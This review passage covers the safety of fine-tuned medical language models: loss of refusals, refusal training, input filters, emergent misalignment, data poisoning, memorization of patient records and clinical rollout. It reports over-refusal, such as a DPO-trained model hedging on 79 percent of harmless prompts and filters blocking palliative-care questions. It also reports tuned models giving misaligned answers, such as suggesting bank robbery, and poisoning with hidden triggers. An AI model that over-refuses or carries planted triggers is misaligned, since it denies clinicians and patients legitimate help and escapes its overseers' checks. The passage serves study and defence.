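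A model judge scores every answer on four measures. The unsafe response rate is the share of answers with any unsafe medical content, even if it is hedged. The actionable harm rate counts only answers with concrete steps someone could follow. Refusal adequacy measures whether a refusal prevents the harm and includes an explanation, with half credit for a bare refusal. Safe helpfulness measures whether an answer leaves out the dangerous details but still offers useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor.

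| Model | Unsafe responses | Actionable harm | Refusal adequacy | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% | 51.0% | 48.1% |

The judge was GPT-5 according to the main text and GPT-5-mini according to the appendix. It agreed with human labels on whether an answer was unsafe in 91 percent of 200 cases. That is good enough to distinguish a rate of 2 percent from one of 60 percent, but it leaves small differences uncertain.

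Models gave unsafe answers much more often in some categories than in others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 11.8 percent of requests about illegal organ removal and anesthesia, which accounted for 13 of its roughly 18 unsafe answers in the whole test. Grok 4.3, a commercial model, gave unsafe answers to 8.7 percent of requests overall but to 75.5 percent of those about chemical and biological weapons.

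### Whether UltraMedical ever learned to refuse

Li and colleagues present the rise from 1.6 to 61.2 percent as their clearest example of damage from medical fine-tuning. The comparison is valid only if UltraMedical's developers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the MedHarm paper lists as the base model.

The UltraMedical model that MedHarm tested may have been tuned from a base checkpoint, which has usually had no training in refusing requests. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tuning the base checkpoints of Llama 3. MedHarm tested a later version, built on Llama 3.1, whose records conflict. The text of the model card for Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical* gives the foundation as "Meta's Llama-3.1-8B", without the word "Instruct", but the card's metadata lists the instruct checkpoint.

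The estimated effect of medical training depends heavily on which checkpoint UltraMedical started from. According to the MedHarm appendix, the base checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 59.7 percent of the requests. If UltraMedical started from it, medical training raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points instead of 59.6.

The similar rates don't prove that it did. Zhang and colleagues trained their Llama 3 models on about 410,000 medical and 190,000 general examples, and a similar mix could have removed an instruct model's refusals. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 34 to 59 percent of harmful requests after LoRA tuning on general instruction data alone. The cause of UltraMedical's high rate is therefore unresolved.

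Comparisons that start from a known instruct checkpoint are more useful. One involves the medical model with a rate of 4.8 percent, which Abo El-Enen, Ismail and Nazmy trained with QLoRA, according to *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical Finetuned merged*, a page on a merged copy of the model. Its unsafe answers roughly tripled, from about 18 to about 53 out of 1,100, but remained far below UltraMedical's total of about 670. General fine-tuning had a similar effect in two FuseChat models, which also started from instruct checkpoints. The rate rose from 1.6 to 4.5 percent in the Llama version and from 20.7 to 26.9 percent in the Qwen version.

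Aloe-Beta started from a base checkpoint, and its training data included medical safety examples. Its rate of 23.9 percent is less than half that of the base checkpoint but still far higher than that of Meta's own instruct model. A team that starts from a base checkpoint therefore has to do a lot of safety work that the instruct checkpoint already includes.

### Harmful instructions to a hospital robot

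Nakao and Takemoto (2026) found no consistent effect of medical tuning in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They had 72 language models control a simulated robot in a patient room. In each test, the model received a list of 11 robot skills and one of 270 harmful instructions, in categories such as delaying an emergency response, violating privacy and tampering with medical devices. The model could either refuse or send commands to the robot. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. On average, 54.4 percent of responses violated them.

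The researchers paired each of the 14 medical models with a general counterpart. Seven had lower violation rates than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rates were 3.4 points lower, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.451). With only 14 pairs, the test could miss a moderate effect, but the direction of the difference also varied between models. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

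UltraMedical's result is the reverse of the one on MedHarm. One reason may be that its general counterparts had few refusals for tuning to remove on this task. All 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60 percent, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused nearly everything in MedHarm. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier evidence that refusals learned in conversation carry over poorly to structured output, such as robot commands. A hospital whose model places orders or fills in forms should therefore test refusals in those formats as well as in chat.

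The researchers also rewrote all 270 instructions as harmless ones, and the models wrongly refused an average of 11.9 percent of these. For the 17 models with the highest violation rates, they then added a prompt reminder to behave responsibly, but violations fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B refused 96.3 percent of the harmless instructions, up from 7.0 percent, which would make it useless as a robot controller.

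### Strengthening refusals with KTO and DPO

Preference training can make refusals much more frequent, though not always in the right places. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, trained four small models in repeated cycles of KTO and DPO. Their prompts came from CARES, a synthetic dataset with four levels of harm. A typical harmless prompt asks what doctors consider before referring a patient to a specialist. Each cycle works as follows:

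1. The model answers about 8,200 training prompts.
2. A judge labels each answer as accepting the request, showing caution or refusing. In the main experiment, the original version of the model being trained is the judge.
3. A scoring rule turns the label into a safety score. On a harmless prompt, only a direct answer earns a point. On the most harmful prompts, only a refusal does. A cautious answer earns a full point at the mild level and half a point at the moderate level.
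4. KTO trains the model on these answers. Those with a full point count as good and the rest as bad.
5. For DPO, the original model writes a second answer with a different behavior, such as a refusal where the first answer complied. If the judge confirms the behavior, the two answers become a preference pair. Otherwise the researchers discard them.
6. DPO training continues from the KTO model. The researchers compare the two versions on 1,000 other prompts, and the better one enters the next cycle.

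They make that comparison with a weighted measure:

overall = 0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − over-refusal rate)

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses or answers with caution. After one cycle, the DPO version of Meditron-8B, a medical model, had raised its safety score on the test prompts from 0.57 to 0.81. Its over-refusal rate had risen from 17 to 79 percent. Nghiem and colleagues describe the higher safety score as the largest improvement among their models, but their own measure gives a different verdict:

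Before: 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.67

After: 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.57

The trained model would have the higher combined score only if safety had a weight above about 0.72. Its safety score is also less impressive than it looks, because about 78 percent of the CARES test prompts are harmful to some degree, so a program that refused everything would score about 0.78.

The figures imply that training raised the model's score on harmful prompts from about 0.50 to 0.97. But the model also learned to refuse or hedge on nearly all the harmless prompts.

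| Version of Meditron-8B | Safety score | Over-refusal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (test prompts) | 0.57 | 17% | 0.67 |
| One cycle, DPO, judged by the model itself (test prompts) | 0.81 | 79% | 0.57 |
| Five cycles, DPO, judged by the model itself (validation prompts) | 0.82 | 53% | 0.68 |
| Two cycles, KTO, judged by Llama 3B (validation prompts) | 0.69 | 19% | 0.74 |
| A program that refuses everything | 0.78 | 100% | 0.47 |

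The scores for the trained versions are based on labels from GPT-4o-mini. By those labels, four more cycles only brought the model back to about where it had started. Using Llama 3B as the judge worked better. Safety improved less, but over-refusal hardly changed. Meditron-8B had been a poor judge of itself, agreeing only modestly with GPT-4o-mini (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while Llama 3B reached 0.59.

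Each cycle compares the KTO version with the DPO version, but never with the model from before training, so the procedure selects one of them even if both are worse than the original. A team using this method should include the original model in every comparison and keep it if neither new version is better.

It is unclear how strong Meditron-8B's refusals were initially. Nghiem and colleagues describe it as a variant of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its model card, LiGHT's *Llama-3.1-Meditron3-8B*, mentions a Llama 3.1 "base model", a term that medical developers often use loosely. The prompts are also synthetic, and the researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's labels by hand on only 200 answers, so the over-refusal rate in a real clinic could be quite different.

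### External filters

A hospital can also leave the model unchanged and filter out dangerous requests before they reach it, usually with a small classifier. Li and colleagues tested four filters on the MedHarm requests and on 1,000 harmless exam questions.

| Filter | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
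| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% |

These figures are approximate. The appendix gives lower rates for harmless questions, 6.4 percent for Llama Guard and 1.3 percent for ShieldGemma. The paper also reports that ShieldGemma blocked 1,044 dangerous requests, which is 94.9 percent rather than 98.5 percent.

A filter helps most when the model refuses too little. Llama Guard reduced the unsafe responses of OpenBioLLM 8B from 61.8 to 0.1 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already gave few unsafe responses, and adding the filter cut its safe helpfulness from 96.2 to 1.3 percent because a standard refusal replaced the model's more useful replies. A bare refusal could harm someone who writes about suicide. A clinic can write its own message for blocked requests, with emergency contacts and a way to reach staff, and send a copy of the request to a clinician.

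The harmless questions that filters block are often ones clinicians need to ask. Llama Guard rejected questions about relieving breathing distress in palliative care and about preventing respiratory depression in intensive care. Exam questions probably differ from a clinic's messages, so a hospital should measure false alarms on its own messages.

### Protecting refusals during tuning

The best-supported precaution is to mix safety examples into the training data, meaning dangerous requests with good refusals as their reference answers. Hsiung and colleagues tried this with their Llama 2 model, along with a variant that links safe answers to a secret phrase, which the provider then includes in the model's prompts. The table shows the share of harmful answers after tuning.

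| Training data | No safety examples | Safety examples added | Safety examples with a secret phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 29.7% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| General instructions | 32.3% | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| 100 harmless list questions | 69.7% | 60.7% | 53.7% |

For the first two datasets, ordinary safety examples made up 3 percent of the data and those with a secret phrase 1 percent. The summaries did not get worse, scoring 51.2 on ROUGE-1 with safety examples and 51.0 without them. For the list questions, most of the damage remained even when safety examples made up 10 percent of the data. The results are encouraging for clinical summarization, but they come from an old model and general data. Aloe-Beta's result on MedHarm is also encouraging, although safety examples were not the only difference between its training and that of other medical models.

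Other choices may prevent some of the damage. Starting from an instruct checkpoint keeps the refusals the developer trained, and LoRA weakened them less than full fine-tuning did. Given what Fraser and colleagues found, rewriting the reference answers in the model's own words, the remedy for forgetting described earlier, might also protect refusals. None of these studies tested that on medical data.

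Teams that take these precautions still need to test the model. Before and after every tuning run, a team should give it the same two sets of prompts. One set contains dangerous requests from each category that matters for the planned use, and the other contains harmless questions on the same subjects, such as a patient asking about the safe daily limit of a painkiller or a nurse asking about the signs of an overdose. If the tuned model refuses more of the dangerous requests but also starts refusing the harmless questions, tuning has replaced one problem with another.

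A good refusal result from one training run is weak evidence of how the next will behave. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different random seeds, and compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The team should run refusal tests, like the accuracy tests, with the planned prompt and any filter.

The right answer depends on the task. A chatbot for patients should withhold instructions for an overdose and direct the person to urgent help. A triage model that receives a message about an overdose should label it urgent. A refusal would be an error, because nobody might then read the message. The triage model's set of harmless prompts should therefore include real descriptions of self-harm, poisoning and drug use, each with the correct label.

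## Wrong, poisoned and private training data

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Data that contains wrong advice, planted misinformation or details that identify patients can do other damage that refusal tests do not measure. A model can learn all of these while its score on an accuracy test improves.

### Wrong advice

A model trained on wrong health answers will probably give wrong health answers. It may also start to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first saw it when GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code, began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

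Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad advice has the same effect. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail, and their mistakes were harder to spot.

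The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked it 44 questions on various subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every copy trained on wrong answers gave some misaligned ones, while the copies trained on correct answers gave none. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

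Training on subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong ones. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Wang and colleagues think the training strengthens a character that the model learned during pretraining. Characters who give bad medical advice in stories often do other bad things too, so imitating one changes the model's behavior outside medicine as well. They found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

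Subtly wrong health answers caused mild misalignment even when they made up only a quarter of the training set. When only 5 percent of the answers were wrong, the model's responses to the 44 questions showed no misalignment, but the internal pattern was already more active. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, so a model judge that consistently scores bad advice higher could do the same during GRPO.

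Fine-tuning on any data might have this effect, so a test needs a control. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the bad answers cause the misalignment.

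The eight models differed widely, and size did not explain the differences. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behavior, Ministral 3 14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8 27B only 0.001. LoRA reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, so its low score may not mean that it is safer. Domingues and colleagues also scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Training on one dataset of wrong math answers led to a score of zero on the eight questions that most studies use, but raised deception by 0.31.

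Some bad training examples do more harm than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a small open model on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and 45 percent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Training on a random 5 percent, about 300 examples, did as much damage as training on all of them.

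The most influential examples differed between models, so a hospital cannot rely on a list of them made for another model. The study covered car, career and education advice but not health. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, an automatic harm classifier ranked nearly all the bad advice as more harmful than the good. It would probably be much worse at detecting a slightly wrong drug dose.

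### Whether ordinary data removes the problem

Mixing ordinary chat data into harmful training data appears to greatly reduce emergent misalignment. For *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, with general chat making up half of the training data. Both generally behaved well on unrelated questions. The experiment also included models trained on risky sports and financial advice. Only one of the six models, a finance model, showed emergent misalignment.

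However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing good examples with bad ones can hide the problem. They trained models on such mixtures, then tested them with ordinary questions and with questions that resembled the bad examples. For the models trained on insecure code, the only resemblance was an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Model and bad share of training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the bad data |
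|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7%, depending on the question |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

Training on good data afterwards had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment by training on 120 examples of correct code, but they tested without such cues. Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to cued questions after training on 10,000 examples of good chat. The medical models in *Activation Oracles* might also misbehave if a question looked enough like their training data.

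This matters more for a clinical model than for a general chatbot. A hospital usually trains a model with the same prompt and note format it will use in practice, so every request could contain the cue.

### How realistic the wrong answers are

In most of these experiments with deliberately wrong datasets, a model wrote the bad answers on instruction, and every answer in the bad set was wrong. Errors in clinical records, by contrast, are scattered and mostly honest, such as an outdated treatment, a mistaken pronoun or a diagnosis copied from an old note, and they don't suggest a character who wants to hurt people.

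The error rates are also lower. In the French exam collection described earlier, an expert found that about 11 percent of the answers checked were wrong or outdated. That is less than half the share that made GPT-4o misbehave, but above the 5 percent at which the internal pattern first appeared. Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary data written by people, which caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

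Ordinary clinical errors are therefore more likely to teach a model those particular errors than to change its behaviour overall. Systematic faults are more worrying because they make the training set more like the experimental ones. For example, a faulty script might swap the "urgent" and "not urgent" labels, or a model might write thousands of reference answers from an outdated guideline. None of these studies trained on real clinical records with their natural errors, so the risk is hard to quantify.

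Before release, a team can have clinicians check a random sample of the training answers. As in the triage test plan, the sample needs about 150 answers for the team to be fairly sure of finding an error if 2 percent are wrong. The team should also ask the tuned and untuned models the same questions about money, relationships, honesty and power, first plainly and then inside the clinic's prompt and note format. If the tuned model does worse, the team can train another copy on the same prompts with corrected answers to find out whether the wrong answers caused the difference.

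### Planted misinformation

Poisoning means deliberately planting bad examples in training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by adding false medical information to a widely used collection of pretraining text. The misinformation made up 0.001 percent of the training data, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

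The increase is modest, but the usual tests would not reveal it to a hospital. The hospital also couldn't inspect the data, since few developers publish their pretraining data. The poisoning rate of 0.001 percent does not carry over to fine-tuning, because in a set of 5,000 examples it amounts to a twentieth of one example.

As a defense, Alber and colleagues compared the model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. This check caught 91.9 percent of harmful answers, but roughly a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless. Because it examines the output, it works the same way whether an error comes from an attacker, an old guideline or chance. It can't catch errors about an individual patient, such as naming the wrong kidney, because a general database doesn't contain that patient's details.

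Adding clean data often protects a model from poisoned data, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it made the poison stronger. In their main experiment, the planted behavior was answering in German, which is harmless, and all the poisoned prompts shared one feature. A model trained on the poisoned examples alone never answered in German. After the researchers added many clean examples of the same kind without that feature, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts with the feature and to none without it. None of the training examples contained any German, so a person reading them would have found nothing wrong.

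A similar experiment used examples of a model cheating on graded tasks. Clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent when the identifying feature was present, but left it about the same under a normal prompt. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to link the behavior to the feature from the contrast between cheating examples that have it and clean examples that don't. If every example has the feature, the training data doesn't show that the behavior depends on it.

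These experiments did not use medical data, but they undermine the common practice of checking such data by testing each source separately. Sources that have no effect on their own could still poison a model when combined. Something similar might happen by accident. Suppose one clinic's notes follow an outdated dosing rule and all carry that clinic's header, while notes from ten other clinics follow the current rule. The model could learn to use the old rule whenever the header appears, and its average accuracy would barely fall.

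### Keeping track of where data came from

Reading the examples may not reveal a problem, so a team needs a record of their provenance (where each one came from and what happened to it afterwards).

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Hospital system, site and date of each example | Removing everything from a source that turns out to be faulty |
| Who wrote or edited the answer, or which model and version did | Finding other answers with the same fault |
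| Each processing step, with a digital fingerprint of the resulting file | Detecting any change made after the team approved the data |
| Name, version and fingerprint of the starting checkpoint | Confirming that it is the developer's published model |

Answers that look fine can still pass on habits from the model that generated them. The German habit came from data generated by another copy of the same model, and earlier work found that such hidden transfer requires the two models to share a starting point. A team should therefore be especially careful with synthetic answers from a model related to the one it is tuning. It should also limit who can add or change examples, and have a second person approve each new source.

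The most useful test before release is to train the model on the final mixture, then again with each source left out in turn. This is practical for small models, since the pathology project described earlier needed only one to three hours per training run. The team then asks every version the same clinical questions while changing details that should not matter, such as the site, template, date or clinician's name. If changing one of these details changes an answer, and the effect disappears when a source is left out, the team can look for the cause in that source. The test can still miss a feature that nobody thought to vary, so it does not replace the provenance record.

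### What models memorize from patient records

A tuned model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training examples word for word. Researchers usually measure this by giving the model the beginning of a training record and counting how much of its continuation matches the original in runs of at least 30 tokens. Others count the names or diagnoses it reveals. Researchers can also test for membership inference, which means an outsider can tell that a particular record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if all the records came from an HIV clinic. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025) tested membership inference on a model that answers questions about health records.

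In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), researchers tuned models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Diagnosis improved, but the models reproduced between 2 and 30 percent of the tested text in matching runs of 30 tokens. They also reproduced 3,192 items of legally protected information, such as names and dates. People who read 200 of the outputs found that 98 contained possibly sensitive details not covered by the legal definition, including family relationships and stigmatized diagnoses.

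Memorized text can be harmless, such as a clinical guideline or a standard disclaimer. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real disclosures from harmless memorization. They further pretrained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family medicine patients, then prompted it with details that different people might plausibly know about a patient.

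When the prompt contained only public facts, such as age, sex and occupation, the model did no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. But it copied text from the patient's notes in 95.9 percent of attempts when the prompt included the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, all of which might appear on an appointment reminder. With those details, its disclosures scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

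To rule out good guesses by the model, the researchers compared these patients with similar ones whose notes were not in the training data. The average score was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, so most of what the model revealed above chance came from memory. However, 36 percent of the copied tokens were template text, such as "negative for chest pain", which reveals little about any patient.

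This is close to a worst case. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, the notes still contained names, and the model was trained on every note three times, with no later training to follow instructions or refuse requests. A model that learns only short answers from each note probably leaks less, although the Yale results show that task-specific tuning can leak too.

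Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found much less direct leakage. They used QLoRA to tune a 1-billion-weight Llama model to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries. Given the exact text before a patient's name, the tuned model produced the right name about once in the whole test. When also given the name's first letter, it produced a correct name 91 times in one run, but only 15 different names. The untuned model also produced 15 different names, so some apparent leaks are lucky guesses at common names. Any count of leaked identifiers should therefore be compared with the same count from the untuned model.

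The studies also differ on how much repetition contributes to memorization. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5 percent of the revealing passages appeared in several of the patient's notes, which suggests that copying text from visit to visit helps a model memorize it. In the German data, how often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Deleting copied text before training takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it won't eliminate memorization.

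### What the protections cost

Removing identifiers is the usual first step. *Morpheus* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running locally removed 99.2 percent of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters. The model also wrongly deleted 2.4 percent of all characters, or 72 in a 3,000-character letter, which is enough to lose several drug names. The test covered only names, birth dates, addresses and patient numbers. In the paper's own evaluation on Greek text, 254 of the 271 identifiers that remained were dates of care or names of institutions. Ronaghi and colleagues used visit dates and clinic names, among other details, to obtain patients' notes.

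A high removal score can also be misleading if the people who labeled the test letters overlooked some identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports identifiers that both the software and the reference labels had missed. Even removing every identifier leaves clues to a patient's identity, such as a rare disease combined with an unusual job. Removal should still make leaks of memorized text less harmful, because the text is harder to connect to a person.

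**Differential privacy** limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. This mathematically limits what the model can reveal about that example. If the limit applies to each note separately, a patient with 20 notes has weaker protection than a patient with one.

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with two methods applied after SFT, unlearning and DPO. Unlearning trains the model to make chosen names less probable. For DPO, they used passages from the records as the rejected answers and the same passages with the identifiers masked as the preferred answers. The table shows averages over several runs with the 1-billion-weight model.

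| Method | Quality of follow-up plans (similarity to the reference) | Correct names, given the preceding text and first letter | Different names among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.719 | 45.6 | 14.0 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 13.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.721 | 31.0 | 13.0 |

All three methods reduced the total by about a third or more, but the number of different names hardly changed. Differential privacy reduced performance only slightly here, but much more on a smaller task. When the researchers used it to train a model to extract facts from 2,553 pathology reports, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.55, although the ordinary SFT model had not revealed any names in the basic test.

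DPO worked best with an 8-billion-parameter model. In a single run, it cut the number of correct names the model produced from 48 to 3, while differential privacy left 50. The quality score of the plans fell from 0.739 to 0.701. DPO may have taught the model to withhold names without removing them from its weights, so a different prompt might still bring them out.

**Restricted access** limits who can exploit memorization but does not reduce it. The hospital keeps the model and its adapters on its own machines, treats them as patient records and logs every request. It then can't publish the model or share it with another hospital without a new privacy review. Access rules also have to cover hospital staff, since someone in billing may know a patient's visit date without having permission to read the notes. For triage or coding, software can reject any output that isn't on a list of allowed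 labels, which stops the model from printing a name and makes it little less useful.

Before release, a team can check for leaks by comparing patients in the training set with similar patients whose records were kept out of it. The team prompts the tuned and untuned models with details that a relative, a billing clerk or a stranger might know. It then counts the names, diagnoses and copied passages in the output, leaving out template text. If the tuned model reveals more about the training patients than about the others, and the untuned model does not, the tuned model has memorized training records. A small test can miss rare leaks, so the team should include as many patients with rare or stigmatized conditions as it can.

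## Introducing a tuned model in a clinic and monitoring it

A model that does well on stored records can still fail in daily use. Live messages may arrive incomplete, a change elsewhere in the hospital's software may alter the input, and staff may trust the model too much or ignore it. A clinic can limit the harm by increasing the model's influence in steps and deciding in advance which results would stop each step. The table uses message triage as an example.

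| Step | What the clinic does | Results that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Tests the final model on its own recent messages | More missed emergencies than the agreed limit, or no advantage over current sorting |
| Silent running | Runs the model on live messages without showing staff the labels | Accuracy well below the earlier test, missing input, or labels that arrive too late to help |
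| Supervised use | Shows staff the labels, but a person decides every case | Staff let the model's errors through, or checking takes as long as sorting |
| Wider use | Lets the model route some messages alone and checks a sample | A dangerous miss, or an error rate above the limit |

After stopping, the clinic usually fixes the problem and repeats the step. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a similar sequence for models that help choose heart rhythm drugs, but adds a randomized trial before routine use. One clinic could hardly run such a trial for a model that sorts messages, but when a model influences treatment, a trial is the most reliable way to learn whether patients do better.

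### Running silently beside staff

In a silent trial, the model processes live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its output. *The silent trial* describes one that exposed a serious failure in a model that predicted from images whether an infant had a blocked kidney. This was not a language model. Its AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages and the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of silent cases. The useless predictions harmed nobody because no doctor saw them. A new note template could reduce a language model's performance in the same way.

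During silent running, the clinic should record how often input is missing, how long each answer takes and how often the model receives something it was not built for, such as a message in an untested language. To measure accuracy, a clinician can review every case where the model and staff disagree. The clinician also needs to read a sample of the cases where they agree, since both may miss the same emergency. Summaries and draft replies take more work to check, because someone has to compare each one with the record.

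A clinic that receives 200 messages per weekday, 5 percent of them urgent, would need about five weeks to collect the 236 urgent messages in the earlier test plan. The model, prompt and software have to stay the same throughout, because results from before a change would not apply to the system the team plans to use.

Silent trials are becoming more common. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them in pathology, cites a review that found 75 in 16 countries. In one British trial, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the researchers used the silent results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. But there is no standard method. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports wide variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure.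 A vendor's statement that its model passed a silent trial therefore means little without details of how the trial was run and what it measured.

### Prospective studies of tuned models

Few tuned generative models have been tested in a prospective study, which follows new cases as they arrive. The best-known early study of a tuned language model tested NYUTron, which researchers at NYU Langone Health trained on the hospital system's own notes and tuned to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The study, published in 2023, ran the model on live discharges without letting it affect care, so it could measure how accurate the predictions were but not whether they helped anyone. NYUTron is now mainly of historical interest because it is an older kind of model that gives a probability instead of writing text.

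*CLR-voyance* (2026) describes a tuned model that drafts clinical notes and has been in routine use at a public hospital for over six months. The researchers first spent five months collecting feedback from clinicians. Models trained with SFT and DPO on internal notes learned the drafting style reliably but did poorly on the parts that require reasoning, such as the assessment and plan. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights, the largest the hospital's hardware could support. The hospital network adopted it after a positive pilot. Clinicians choose which parts of a note it drafts, then accept or edit the text before saving it.

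The paper reports that the model used 1.03 trillion tokens across thousands of notes. That is more than a million tokens per note, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Heavy use shows that the system runs and that clinicians find it convenient, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than a measured effect on errors or on patients.

Other tuned models have good test scores but no field study. The 1.7-billion-weight model in *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026) extracts clinical actions from what a doctor says. On 98 test utterances, tuning raised its share of acceptable results from 48.0 to 98.0 percent. An untuned model nearly five times as large reached 85.7 percent. The paper describes a study with practicing physicians as the most important next step, because the test cannot show whether the tool saves time.

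### A randomized trial of a general model

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from a trial of GPT-4o, a general model. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (primary care providers with a three-year diploma) in Kenya to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool read what the officer entered in the record and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

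Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Oddly, the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, perhaps because patients were spread unevenly. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without.

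In a review of 2,000 visits, officers who had the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), also found improvements in care but no significant difference in how patients said they were doing. Better records are therefore a poor substitute for patient outcomes when a hospital judges a tuned model.

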